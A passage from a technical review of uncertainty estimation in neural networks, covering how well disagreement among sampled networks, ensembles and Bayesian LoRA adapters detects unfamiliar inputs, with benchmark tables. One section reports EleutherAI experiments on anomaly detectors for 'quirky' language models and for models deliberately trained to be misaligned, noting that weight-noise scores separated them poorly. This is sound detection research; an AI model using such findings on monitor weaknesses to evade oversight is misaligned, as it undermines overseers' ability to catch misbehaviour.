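For a single network, local spread clearly improved predictions. In ensembles of ten or more networks, it usually made them worse. More parameter variance still went with better OOD detection, but the gain in AUROC was very small and often came with worse results on familiar data. On the molecules, the spread did not explain why SWAG beat the ordinary ensemble, because an ensemble that used only the centre of each SWAG distribution did better than one that included the spread.

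Jordahn and colleagues then changed the variance directly, multiplying every covariance matrix by a factor between 0.001 and 1. In almost every case, shrinking the spread improved the log-likelihood on familiar photographs. For some SWAG ensembles, an intermediate spread did better than both the full spread and none. They reported this experiment only for familiar data. Repeating it with OOD images would be one of the cleanest tests of the claim across posteriors, because only the variance would change.

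Neither too few samples nor poor weighting of the members explains the loss on familiar data, because the results levelled off at 200 samples and weights learned from held-out data were almost equal. Jordahn and colleagues suggest several other causes, including crude approximations, unsuitable priors and sensitivity to rescaling. They also tuned each member's spread separately, and an average of well-calibrated models can be underconfident. The exact posterior might therefore avoid this trade-off.

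### Random perturbations of the weights

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), from the language-model research group EleutherAI, examines a related quantity called local volume, which reflects how far a trained network's weights can move before its behaviour changes. The paper defines local volume as the probability that weights drawn from a Gaussian or uniform prior would fall in a region where the network behaves in a given way. The estimated volume decreased during training and was smaller for networks that overfitted than for networks that generalised.

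The estimate takes three steps:

1. Draw random directions in weight space.
2. Move the weights along each direction until the output distribution differs from the original by a fixed KL divergence, for example 0.01.
3. Compute a volume from the distances travelled.

With $d$ weights and a uniform prior, the volume is proportional to the average of $r^d$, where $r$ is the distance travelled. For ten million weights, increasing $r$ by one part in a million multiplies $r^d$ by about 22,000, so a few directions with unusually large $r$ can dominate the average.

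EleutherAI thought that anomalous behaviour might break down faster than normal behaviour when someone adds noise to the weights. If so, an anomalous input should have a small volume. They computed a separate volume for each input and tested the idea on "quirky" language models, which behave in one of two ways depending on a name in the prompt. A detector learns from a trusted set of prompts and has to flag anomalous ones in a test set. In the version that EleutherAI's *mad research update* describes, the test prompts also contain new names and harder questions, so a prompt can differ from the trusted set without producing anomalous behaviour. The task is hard in general. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) found detectors that did well on some tasks but none that worked across all models and tasks.

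EleutherAI tried two scores. The first flagged inputs with a small average volume. The second measured the distance needed along the same random directions for every input, and flagged inputs whose list of distances was far from those of the trusted prompts. The table compares both scores with detectors that look for unusual activations, the signals inside the network.

| Score | Average AUROC | Datasets |
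|---|---|---|
| Small local volume | 0.380 | 8 |
| Unusual list of distances | 0.572 | 10 |
| Unusual activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.741 | 10 |
| Unusual activations, local outlier factor | 0.762 | 10 |

An AUROC of 0.380 means that the anomalous inputs tended to have larger volumes, the opposite of what EleutherAI expected. Reversing the score would give 0.620, still well below the AUROCs of the activation methods, and would mean choosing the direction after seeing the results.

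The group also compared whole models, including some deliberately trained to be misaligned. Large random perturbations of the activations in one layer changed the misaligned models' outputs more than the aligned models' outputs. Weight noise changed the misaligned models' outputs slightly less on average, and the volume separated misaligned from aligned models poorly. This discrepancy between activation perturbations and weight noise remained when the group restricted the weight noise to the same layer.

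EleutherAI explains this failure by arguing that parameters are "inherently meaningless and uninterpretable" because they compress all the training data in a complex way. The group has turned to studying how a model's behaviour depends on its training data. Its explanation is consistent with the difficulty of interpreting individual weights, but it is too broad to account for the failure, which may have a more specific cause.

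For a small step of length $r$ in a unit direction $u$, the KL divergence at input $x$ is about $\tfrac{1}{2} r^2\, u^\top F(x)\, u$, where the matrix $F(x)$ describes how sensitive the output is to each combination of weights. A random direction in a space with very many dimensions typically gives $u^\top F(x)\, u \approx \mathrm{tr}\,F(x)/d$, so the distance needed to reach a divergence of $\kappa$ is about

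$$r(x) \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\kappa d}{\mathrm{tr}\,F(x)}}.$$

Typical distances therefore reflect the output's total sensitivity to the weights, whether or not the training data constrained them. Predictive disagreement, $U(x) \approx J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^\top$, instead scales these sensitivities by the posterior covariance $\Sigma$. In the linear model trained on ten points at $(\pm 1, 0)$, the inputs $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ have derivatives of the same length and so the same local volume, but their predictive variances are 0.09 and 1.

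The poor AUROCs are evidence against using overall sensitivity to random weight noise as a warning signal. They do not refute the claim across inputs, because that claim is about networks sampled from the posterior. Miani's detector uses the same kind of derivatives but discards the part that the training data constrain, and he reports strong results on OOD inputs. The quirky prompts also differ from OOD inputs, since a prompt can trigger anomalous behaviour without being improbable under the training distribution.

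### What the sampled networks disagree about

Two networks from the same posterior may use different features of an image to reach the same answer. Bykov, Höhne and colleagues studied this in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) using attribution maps, which score how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. They computed a map for each of 100 sampled networks, then took percentiles of each pixel's score across the networks. If a pixel's 5th percentile is positive, the pixel counted in favour of the prediction in at least about 95% of the networks, while a positive 95th percentile means it did so in at least about 5%.

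The images were handwritten digits placed on unrelated photographs, so that it was clear which pixels should matter. The table shows the share of positive relevance that fell on the digit.

| Map | Deep ensemble | Laplace | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Average | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 95th percentile | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.87 |

With the deep ensemble and dropout, the pixels that nearly all the networks relied on were almost entirely on the digit, while some of the pixels that only a few relied on were in the background. Some of the spread therefore came from reliance on irrelevant features. The Laplace figure of 0.78 has a standard deviation of 0.41 across images, as it would if 78% of the images scored 1 and the rest 0. If so, the networks may have had no positive pixels in common on the images that scored 0.

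But features that few networks use are sometimes relevant. On microscope images of lung cancer, Bykov and colleagues compared the maps with cancer cells that pathologists had marked. The AUROC for locating the cells was 0.60 with the 1st percentile, 0.65 with an ordinary single-network map and 0.72 with the 99th percentile. Some of the sampled networks evidently used real signs of cancer that others did not use.

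In *Visualizing the Diversity of Representations Learned by Bayesian Neural Networks*, Grinwald, Bykov and colleagues (2023) studied what each sampled network had learned in general by generating an image that strongly activates its output for a chosen class. They trained another network to measure how much these images differ in content. Across 100 sets of 100 sampled networks, the diversity of a set's images had a correlation of 0.83 with the set's average predictive entropy. This resembles the claim across posteriors, with the variance of learned features in place of the variance of weights. But they measured entropy on ordinary data, and it includes aleatoric uncertainty.

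By this measure, dropout around one solution produced more diversity than SWAG around ten separately trained solutions. Fort and colleagues had found that separate training produces more diverse predictions than sampling around one solution. The results may conflict because Grinwald and colleagues trained a separate distance measure for each method, so the scales may not match. At higher dropout rates, some of the diversity may also come from damage to the network. Raising the rate from 5% to 25% increased diversity but lowered accuracy from 55.7% to 51.7% and made the generated images worse.

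One example from Grinwald and colleagues shows how differences in learned features lead networks to disagree. They sampled ten dropout networks from a scene classifier and gave them a photograph of a farm, which only four classified correctly. The "farm" images generated for the other six mostly contained animals, but the photograph had none. When the researchers pasted a small sheep into the photograph, all ten networks classified it correctly.

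The networks disagreed about the photograph because it contained some of the features they had learned for "farm" and lacked others. They could disagree about an unfamiliar image for the same reason. But if the image contains a feature that all the sampled networks rely on, they can agree on a wrong class, however different their weights are.

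## Benchmarks: does disagreement detect unfamiliar inputs?

Sampled networks may disagree about some unfamiliar photographs but not others, so benchmarks measure how well disagreement works as a detector over thousands of inputs.

### How a detection benchmark works

A researcher trains a classifier on one dataset, such as the CIFAR-10 photographs, and mixes that dataset's test images with images from a different dataset, such as house numbers. Every image gets a score, and the AUROC measures how well the score separates the two sources.

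The second dataset represents all the unfamiliar inputs the network might meet, so the result depends heavily on the choice of dataset. In one experiment by Raina and Schmah, the predictive entropy of a BNN trained on CIFAR-10 reached an AUROC of 0.97 against texture images but only 0.83 against CIFAR-100 photographs. Datasets also differ in brightness, sharpness and framing, and a score can separate them by these differences without responding to the content of the images.

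Benchmarks often contain equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, which hides how far false alarms can outnumber correct detections when unfamiliar inputs are rare. A threshold on the same entropy score that caught 95% of the CIFAR-100 images also flagged 54% of the familiar ones. If 100 of 10,000 inputs were unfamiliar, that threshold would catch 95 of them and raise about 5,300 false alarms.

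Predictive entropy and top-class confidence reflect each network's own uncertainty as well as disagreement between networks. The most informative test of the hypothesis therefore compares mutual information, which measures only the disagreement, with the confidence of an ordinary single network.

### An early large comparison

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared the common methods on images, text and advertising data. The methods included dropout, mean-field variational inference, ensembles of ten networks and temperature scaling, which divides a single network's class scores by a constant chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out familiar data. The researchers tested each method on distorted versions of familiar inputs and on inputs from an unrelated dataset.

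Networks trained on MNIST digits were tested on rotated digits, digits shifted sideways, and unrelated images of letters. Distortion reduced accuracy by similar amounts for all the methods. Variational inference was the least accurate on ordinary digits, but it gave the best probabilities under heavy distortion and was the least confident about the letters. Most of the other methods classified the letters as digits with high confidence.

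"Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?" (Ovadia et al., 2019) tested several methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images with 16 types of distortion at five strengths. Deep ensembles were the most accurate, and their confidence matched their accuracy best under strong distortion. Ensembles of five networks gave most of the benefit, although larger ones, up to 50, still improved a little. Temperature scaling calibrated confidence well on mildly distorted images but much less well on strongly distorted ones.

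But when the CIFAR-10 networks were given images of house numbers, the temperature-scaled network had the highest entropy, even though it is a single network with no others to disagree with it. This is a reason not to judge a detector by its average entropy on unfamiliar inputs. Temperature scaling divides the class scores by a constant, and a constant above 1 raises the entropy of familiar images too. With two classes, it doesn't change the order in which entropy ranks the inputs, so the AUROC stays the same.

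### Small training sets

Raina and Schmah chose small training sets because a prior should help most when data are scarce. They trained a small convolutional BNN on 500, 1,000 or 5,000 MNIST digits, and a larger one on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Both used mean-field variational inference and 500 sampled networks. They compared each BNN with an ordinary network of the same architecture, testing both on four unfamiliar datasets.

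They compared entropy with scores computed from the logits, the raw class scores. One score is the largest logit, where a low value is suspicious. Another measures distance from the training data,

$$d(x) = \lVert z(x) - z(x_k) \rVert,$$

where $z(x)$ is the vector of logits for input $x$, and $x_k$ is the training image whose logits are the $k$-th nearest. A class-based version adds the distance to the nearest class and subtracts the average distance to the others, so it also penalises inputs that lie between classes. For the BNN, Raina and Schmah first averaged the logits over the sampled networks. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the four unfamiliar datasets.

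| Score | MNIST (1,000 images), ordinary | MNIST, BNN | CIFAR-10 (5,000 images), ordinary | CIFAR-10, BNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.733 | 0.918 | 0.905 | 0.912 |
| Mutual information | none | 0.904 | none | 0.687 |
| Largest logit | 0.504 | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.926 |
| Distance | 0.854 | 0.865 | 0.818 | 0.813 |
| Class-based distance | 0.870 | 0.938 | 0.903 | 0.909 |

The BNN beat the ordinary network on every score except plain distance on CIFAR-10. Its gains on MNIST were large, but better features could explain part of them, because with 1,000 digits the BNN also classified more accurately (95% against 88%). With 5,000 digits the accuracies were close (97.9% and 97.0%), yet the BNN's entropy still averaged 0.96 against 0.79 for the ordinary network. Accuracy on familiar digits therefore doesn't fully explain the BNN's lead.

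Both of the best scores use only the averaged logits, so they reflect disagreement indirectly, through cancellation. If one network gives the logits (10, 0) and another gives (0, 10), each has a largest logit of 10, but their average is (5, 5). The largest average logit therefore falls when confident networks disagree, but it also falls when every network is unsure.

Mutual information, the one score that isolates disagreement, was nearly as good as entropy on MNIST but by far the worst score on CIFAR-10, where its AUROC against textures was 0.56. Its false-alarm rate implies that about 45% of the familiar photographs had less disagreement than 95% of the textures, which alone contributes at least 0.43 to the AUROC. For the total to be only 0.56, a random texture can have had higher disagreement than a random photograph from the other 55% at most a quarter of the time. The networks therefore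 usually disagreed more on that 55% of familiar photographs than on textures.

Entropy detected the same textures almost perfectly, so the sampled networks were probably all unsure about them in the same way, which raises entropy but not mutual information. Raina and Schmah blame the prior, which was an independent Gaussian for each weight, derived from a network pretrained on ImageNet. The MNIST experiments used a more flexible mixture of two Gaussians. Their explanation is plausible, but the two experiments also differ in architecture, data and pretraining, so comparing them does not isolate the prior's effect.

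### Patients, weather and film reviews

Most of these benchmarks use small images. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) includes three tests closer to practical use. A network that predicts deaths among adult intensive-care patients received newborns' records, one that forecasts air pollution in Beijing received data from Guangzhou, and one that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative received news articles.

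Their own method factors each weight matrix into a product of two thin matrices, $W = AB^\top$, and places an independent Gaussian on every entry of $A$ and $B$. Because $W_{ij} = \sum_k A_{ik}B_{jk}$, weights in the same row or column share random factors and vary together, unlike in a mean-field Gaussian over $W$ itself. The table gives AUROCs for disagreement, measured by mutual information for the two classifiers and by the standard deviation of the predictions for air pollution.

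| Method | Newborns | Guangzhou | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary network | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Mean-field inference | 0.770 | 0.492 | 0.622 |
| Low-rank method | 0.802 | 0.710 | 0.640 |
| SWAG | 0.634 | 0.585 | 0.613 |
| Deep ensemble, five members | 0.738 | 0.730 | 0.657 |

In the first row, the ordinary network's AUROC is 0.50 by definition, because a single network cannot disagree with itself and all its scores tie. The row therefore doesn't measure how well ordinary networks detect unfamiliar inputs. A fair test would compare disagreement's 0.64 with the AUROC of the ordinary network's softmax confidence or of a distance score. Raina and Schmah's CIFAR-10 experiment allows such a comparison, and there the ordinary network's entropy scored 0.905, while disagreement scored 0.687.

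The results for news articles are modest, given how obviously their subject differs from that of film reviews. The deep ensemble's average mutual information was 55% higher on news than on reviews, but the two distributions overlapped so much that a random news article had higher mutual information than a random review only 66% of the time. Disagreement can therefore be higher on unfamiliar inputs on average and still be a poor detector of individual ones.

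In the air-pollution test, the method that ranked the inputs best did not have reliable prediction intervals, though people often expect the two to go together. The deep ensemble ranked the inputs best, but its intervals contained the true value for only 31% of the familiar test data. SWAG's much wider intervals contained it 97% of the time, but SWAG ranked the inputs considerably worse, so the wider spread did not make its predictions more informative about which city the data came from. The mean-field network did no better than guessing. The low-rank method did better, which suggests that correlations between weights matter outside toy problems too, though the two methods also differ in their number of parameters and effective prior.

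### Which classes the networks disagree about

Mutual information reduces the disagreement on an input to one number. In a companion paper, Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, divide it among the classes. If class $k$ has an average probability of $\mu_k$ across the sampled networks and a variance of $\sigma_k^2$, its contribution is

$$C_k = \frac{\sigma_k^2}{2\mu_k}, \qquad \sum_k C_k \approx I(y; w \mid x, \mathcal{D}).$$

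The formula comes from expanding the entropy to second order around the average prediction. The second derivative of $-p_k \log p_k$ is $-1/p_k$, so the same variance counts for more in a rare class. The approximation is least accurate when the networks disagree most. If two networks output (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), each class has a variance of 0.01 and the contributions sum to 0.020 nats, which matches the exact mutual information to three decimals. If they output (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99), the sum is 0.48 nats, while the exact value is 0.64.

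As a detector, the sum improved only slightly on mutual information. The table shows average AUROCs for low-rank BNNs over five runs.

| Score | Clothing against Japanese characters | Adult patients against newborns |
|---|---|---|
| Top-class confidence | 0.665 | 0.688 |
| Mutual information | 0.724 | 0.802 |
| Sum of class contributions | 0.735 | 0.815 |

Disagreement beats confidence in these tests, unlike in the CIFAR-10 experiment. But both scores come from the same posterior, so the table does not show how a separately trained ordinary network would do. With a deep ensemble on the patient data, the sum and mutual information were nearly equal, at 0.753 and 0.752. Toure and Stephens caution that they are comparing scores on particular shifts and do not claim that any score reliably detects unfamiliar inputs in general.

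The contribution of the class "survives" was on average 2.15 times as high for newborns as for adults, while that of "dies" was only 1.30 times as high. A monitor that used only the "dies" class would have had an AUROC of 0.740 and missed part of the signal.

They also tested whether mutual information leaves out noise by replacing between 10% and 50% of the training labels with random ones. In low-rank networks trained from scratch, mutual information changed by at most 0.4% when aleatoric uncertainty rose by 10%. When they froze a pretrained network and gave a distribution only to the weights of the final part, mutual information changed by 7% to 18% for the same rise. This suggests another possible reason why mutual information failed in Raina and Schmah's pretrained network, although that network had a distribution over all its weights.

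### What disagreement adds to a single network's confidence

Even where disagreement is higher on unfamiliar inputs, it may tell the user little that a single network's uncertainty does not. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested this with a measure of uncertainty that splits exactly. For a vector of class probabilities $p$, let $Q(p) = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, which is zero for a certain prediction. If $\bar p$ is the ensemble's average prediction, then

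$$Q(\bar p) = \underbrace{\sum_k \mathrm{Var}(p_k)}_{\text{disagreement}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,[Q(p)]}_{\text{average uncertainty of the members}}.$$

If unfamiliarity itself makes ensemble members disagree, they should disagree more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones about which they are equally unsure individually. Abe and colleagues tested this with ten architectures trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. Disagreement was higher on the shifted images overall, but among images with the same average member uncertainty, the difference shrank to a few percentage points or lost statistical significance. The members disagreed more on the shifted images mostly because they were individually less sure about them.

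This is strong evidence against the usual explanation of why ensembles work, but it covers only images that belonged to one of the available classes. The test images were either distorted or taken from new collections with the same classes. Networks might behave differently on an image that belongs to none of the classes, and the higher AUROCs for mutual information on newborns and Japanese characters suggest that disagreement sometimes adds useful information.

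Abe and colleagues also explain that disagreement measures how much averaging the members' predictions improves the Brier score, whether or not the input is unfamiliar. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. For any input, disagreement equals the members' average score minus the ensemble's. For example, suppose two members output (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99), and the first class is correct. They score 0.0002 and 1.9602, an average of 0.9802, while the averaged prediction scores 0.5. The difference, 0.4802, is the sum of the variances of the two class probabilities.

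In one comparison, an ensemble of four networks and a single wider network of similar accuracy improved on a single small network for largely the same images. Performance on familiar data also predicted performance on shifted data in the same way for ensembles as for single networks. Ovadia and colleagues had found that doubling the number of filters in a network did not improve its performance under medium or strong distortion. These findings are compatible if the doubled networks also performed worse than the ensemble on familiar data, because the relation concerns models that perform equally well on familiar data, not models of equal size.

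### Why disagreement can shrink in large networks

Larger networks might disagree more, because more weights give a network more ways to fit the same data. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) expected this in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, and also expected disagreement to fall as the training set grew. They trained fully connected networks of many widths on training sets of many sizes, using ensembles of ten networks and, separately, dropout with 30 samples.

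On MNIST, more data did reduce mutual information, but so did more units. On CIFAR-10, mutual information was lowest in large networks trained on few images, where the researchers had expected it to peak. They called this the hole. An ensemble of convolutional networks showed a similar pattern, with mutual information rising as the training set grew to about 1,000 images. Poor accuracy does not explain the hole, because for a given training set the larger networks were somewhat more accurate.

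Detection performance depended on the dataset. With MNIST networks and pictures of clothing, mutual information was higher on the unfamiliar images at every size. With CIFAR-10 networks and house numbers, detection worked well for large networks with plenty of data, but the AUROC fell below 0.5 for large networks with little data and for small networks with a lot. In those cases the networks disagreed less on house numbers than on CIFAR-10 photographs, so the claim across inputs was false even on average. Fellaji and Pennerath did not explain either failure. Scarce data alone cannot be the cause, since Raina and Schmah measured an average mutual information of 0.87 with only 500 digits.

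Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, proposed a mechanism for the effect of size. Suppose someone builds several ensembles and asks how much their averaged predictions differ. If the probability that single networks give to a class has a standard deviation of 0.2, averages over 12 independent networks have a standard deviation of only $0.2/\sqrt{12} \approx 0.06$. As the ensembles grow, their averages converge and the disagreement between them vanishes. None of the original disagreement is lost, because the mutual information splits exactly into a part between ensembles and a part within them:

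$$I_{\text{total}} = I_{\text{between}} + I_{\text{within}}.$$

Averaging moves disagreement from the first part to the second, where a user who sees only the averages cannot observe it. Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network does something similar internally. Each layer adds up the signals of many units, so the network may act as an implicit ensemble of smaller networks. An ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles.

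Kirsch confirmed the explicit version by dividing 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. As the groups grew, the mutual information between them on house numbers fell sharply and the AUROC fell slowly. Some of the drop in AUROC may come from having fewer groups, since two predictions give only a rough estimate of disagreement.

The evidence for wide networks is indirect. Kirsch repeated the MNIST experiment with ensembles of ten and found the same decline in mutual information on both familiar digits and unfamiliar images, while accuracy barely changed. The AUROC for separating digits from clothing rose slightly. The smaller $U(x)$ is harmless for ranking here, but it would mislead anyone who applied a fixed threshold from a smaller network or interpreted the value as an amount of epistemic uncertainty.

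Kirsch then tried to recover the hidden disagreement. Starting from one wide network, he learned ten masks, each keeping some rows and columns of the weight matrices, and trained them to differ as much as possible while still fitting the digits. The ten sub-networks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained wide networks. However, the entropy of their averaged prediction detected clothing images less well than the softmax entropy of the original network. Because the masks were trained to differ, their disagreement shows that a wide network contains varied sub-networks, but it does not show that averaging over them suppressed the disagreement. Kirsch accepts that the experiments are consistent with his hypothesis but do not prove it.

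He also links the collapse to the theory of infinitely wide networks trained by gradient descent, in which all random starts can lead to the same function. This requires the untrained network's output to be negligible. Otherwise the random initial function still affects predictions away from the data, much as the fixed random networks do in Osband and colleagues' ensembles. The collapse comes from how people train and sample large networks. The exact posterior's predictive variance does not collapse with width, since with suitably scaled priors it approaches that of a Gaussian process. It need not grow with the number of weights either, so Fellaji and Pennerath's expectation of a peak was too simple.

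Either way, this counts against the claim across posteriors. Unconstrained weights can increase the total variance of an exact posterior, as in the three-weight linear model, but the trained ensembles of larger networks disagreed less.

### Uncertain labels and unfamiliar inputs

Distance scores measure how closely an input resembles the training data rather than how much networks disagree. In the HMC experiments, the Mahalanobis distance between internal features detected house numbers far better than the sampled posterior did. But Raina and Schmah's plain distance between logits averaged 0.82 on CIFAR-10, lower than the score for an ordinary network's entropy, perhaps because ten class scores retain too little of the image. Distance scores also can't distinguish an unfamiliar image from a familiar one if the network produces the same features for both.

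A more basic criticism is that disagreement about labels is not the same as unfamiliarity. Newborns differ from adult patients in almost every measurement, but only 1.1% of those in the data died, compared with 8.4% of the adults. A network that confidently predicted survival for every newborn would be right 98.9% of the time. If the sampled networks all made this prediction, they would show no uncertainty about the label, but a hospital would still want to know that it was applying the model to patients it was never meant for. Networks may also disagree about a typical adult whose outcome depends on a pattern that the training data left undetermined.

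Disagreement is better suited to deciding which predictions to hand to a person. Toure and Stephens tested this on photographs of the retina, where the dangerous error is to classify serious diabetic eye disease as harmless. Their BNN referred the 20% of cases with the highest scores to a doctor and classified the rest. Among the serious cases it kept, it misclassified 40% as harmless when the score was entropy, 34% when it was mutual information and 30% when it was the larger of the two serious grades' contributions $C_k$. All the photographs were of the kind the network had trained on, so disagreement was useful here even though no input was out-of-distribution.

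## Language models with a posterior over some of their weights

A large language model predicts the next word or word fragment (token) of a text, and is too big to train many times, unlike most of the networks in these benchmarks. For a model with 8 billion weights, the covariance matrix of a Gaussian posterior would have $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries. Sampling avoids the matrix, but each sample is a full copy of the model, which takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. HMC would also need far too many passes through the training text, which can contain trillions of tokens.

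A posterior over the pretrained weights may also add little. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, note that pretraining, the first stage of training on general text, uses so much data that the advantages of a posterior are unclear, and that pretrained models seem reasonably well calibrated without one. Fine-tuning, the later training on a specific task, often uses little data and tends to make models overconfident. Researchers therefore usually treat the pretrained weights as fixed and place a distribution only on a small set of weights that fine-tuning changes.

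### Where the distribution goes

The usual choice is a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. Fine-tuning leaves a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices,

$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. If $W_0$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and $r = 8$, the adapter has 65,536 weights, 0.4% as many as $W_0$.

In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of putting a distribution on adapters. BLoB applies Bayes by Backprop to the entries of $A$. ScalaBL inserts a short vector of $r$ random numbers between $B$ and $A$, so only eight numbers per matrix are random in this example, compared with 32,768 for BLoB. A third method, training-free Bayesianization (TFB), adds noise to an already trained adapter. It searches for the largest noise that keeps the loss on the fine-tuning data within a tolerance chosen by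 the user (0.3% in these experiments), so the total variance $V$ depends directly on that choice.

Adapters have the same redundancy as the model $w_1 w_2 x$, because multiplying $B$ by 10 and dividing $A$ by 10 leaves every output unchanged. Comparing $V$ between two adapters is therefore no more reliable than comparing it between two whole networks.

### The Laplace approximation on an adapter

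Yang and colleagues' method, Laplace-LoRA, has four steps:

1. Fine-tune an ordinary adapter, which gives the weights $\hat\theta$.
2. Assume a Gaussian prior with variance $1/\lambda$ for each adapter weight, and compute the curvature $F$ of the training loss at $\hat\theta$. The posterior covariance is $\Sigma = (F + \lambda I)^{-1}$.
3. For a new input $x$, compute the derivatives $J(x)$ of the class scores with respect to the adapter weights. The scores then have covariance $\Lambda(x) = J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^\top$.
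4. Draw scores from a Gaussian with this covariance, centred on the adapter's own scores, turn each draw into probabilities and average them.

The full covariance is still inconveniently large. For the 32,768 weights in $A$ alone, it would have about a billion entries, so the method approximates each block of $F$ by a product of two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs.

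Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the adapter's score favours the first by 3, giving 95% confidence. If the variance of this difference is 0.5, the probit formula lowers the confidence to 94%. If the variance is 20, the confidence falls to 73%. The posterior over the adapter is the same in both cases, so the variances differ only because $J(x)$ differs. The calculation also accounts for which directions the fine-tuning data constrained, which EleutherAI's random weight noise does not.

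### Better calibration on familiar tasks

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from multiple-choice questions like those in the fine-tuning data. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (Dubovik, Marszałek and colleagues, 2026) reprints Yang and colleagues' results for Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. On three sets of science questions, the Laplace step reduced calibration error from 16.1 to 6.4 percentage points, 13.4 to 5.4, and 31.0 to 7.4. Accuracy changed by at most one point.

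Dubovik and colleagues obtained similar calibration with a far smaller posterior. Their updated weights have the form $W_0 + PRQ$, where only the small square matrix $R$ has a distribution. Their posterior took about 16,000 numbers to describe, compared with 5.6 million for Laplace-LoRA, and gave calibration errors of 6.5, 4.6 and 6.4 points on the same three sets. When they built $P$ and $Q$ from random directions instead of the main directions of $W_0$, results usually became much worse, and modelling the covariances more fully did not make up for this. As in smaller networks, the choice of directions mattered more than the number of uncertain weights.

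*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for models with 7 to 30 billion weights, its method reduces calibration error by up to 84% relative to an ordinary adapter, using about 1.2 times the training resources. This doesn't show that a posterior was necessary, because temperature scaling can also greatly reduce an ordinary adapter's calibration error. Samplawski and colleagues applied it to a single ordinary adapter for their smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion weights. On OpenBookQA, the calibration error was 20.9 points for the ordinary adapter, 5.6 with temperature scaling, 5.2 with BLoB and 12.2 with Laplace.

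They think this is partly due to the standard question sets. On many of them, fine-tuning hardly improves the model's accuracy because pretraining has already supplied most of the relevant knowledge. The adapter then has little to learn, and the Bayesian method is mainly a compute-intensive way to adjust confidence.

BLoB's advantage is clearer when fine-tuning data are scarce. On Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, the 14-billion-weight model had a calibration error of 24.1 points after ordinary fine-tuning on 160 examples, and BLoB reduced this to 11.9. With 10,234 examples, BLoB reduced the error from 4.7 to 2.8. Temperature scaling gave an error of 12.4 in the small-data case, but it had an unfair advantage because Samplawski and colleagues chose the scaling constant using a separate set of 30,164 labelled examples, nearly 200 times as many as the adapter learned from.

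### Calibration when the questions change

A user might accept a simpler method on familiar questions but still want a posterior if it gave better warning on new ones. Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned language models on OpenBookQA's elementary science questions, then tested them on biology, computer science, chemistry, mathematics and physics from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. The table gives calibration errors in percentage points for the 14-billion-weight model.

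| Method | OpenBookQA | Average of the five subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 4.6 | 20.8 |
| Temperature scaling | 3.1 | 10.9 |
| Ten separately trained adapters | 2.3 | 12.8 |
| ScalaBL | 1.8 | 12.8 |
| Laplace | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| BLoB | 2.5 | 17.1 |

All the Bayesian methods reduced the error on the new subjects, but temperature scaling reduced it most, except with the 8-billion-weight model, where Laplace did slightly better, at 11.4 points compared with 12.6 for temperature scaling. Ovadia and colleagues found that temperature scaling worked much less well on strongly distorted images, so its success here may mean that the exam questions are not very unfamiliar to the model.

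Laplace's accuracy on OpenBookQA was 94.7%. Confidence cannot exceed 100%, so overconfidence can account for at most 5.3 of the 15.2 points of calibration error, and the rest must be underconfidence. The method had lowered confidence on familiar questions too, and part of its better calibration on the harder subjects probably comes from this general lowering rather than from a response to the change of subject.

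Another of their tests changed how a problem looked but not the reasoning it required. They fine-tuned the 0.6-billion-weight model to evaluate logical formulas, then tested it on equivalent problems drawn as circuits in text characters. Accuracy fell from 85% to 63%, and the ordinary adapter's calibration error rose from 3.1 to 12.6 points. Ten separately trained adapters (13.5) and ScalaBL (12.8) were no better. BLoB's error was 7.9 and TFB's was 3.3, although TFB had done worse than the ordinary adapter on the formulas. On medical scans with heavy added noise, most of the Bayesian methods were much less confident in their wrong answers than the ordinary adapter, but temperature scaling was again competitive.

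### Detecting unfamiliar text

Good calibration on new questions does not show that a score can pick those questions out of a mixture of new and familiar ones. Two experiments measured this ability directly and got opposite results.

In *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*, Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the last attention layer of Llama 3 on science textbooks. That layer has 218 million of the model's 8 billion weights. They sampled from the posterior with ten parallel runs of a version of HMC that estimates gradients from small batches, and kept the last sample of each run. They then had the models fill in the missing last word of 100 scientific statements, first in English and then in Samoan, which was the unfamiliar input.

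| Model | Score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 without fine-tuning | Entropy | 0.62 |
| One fine-tuned model | Entropy | 0.80 |
| Ten sampled models | Entropy of the average | 0.90 |
| Ten sampled models | Mutual information | 0.95 |

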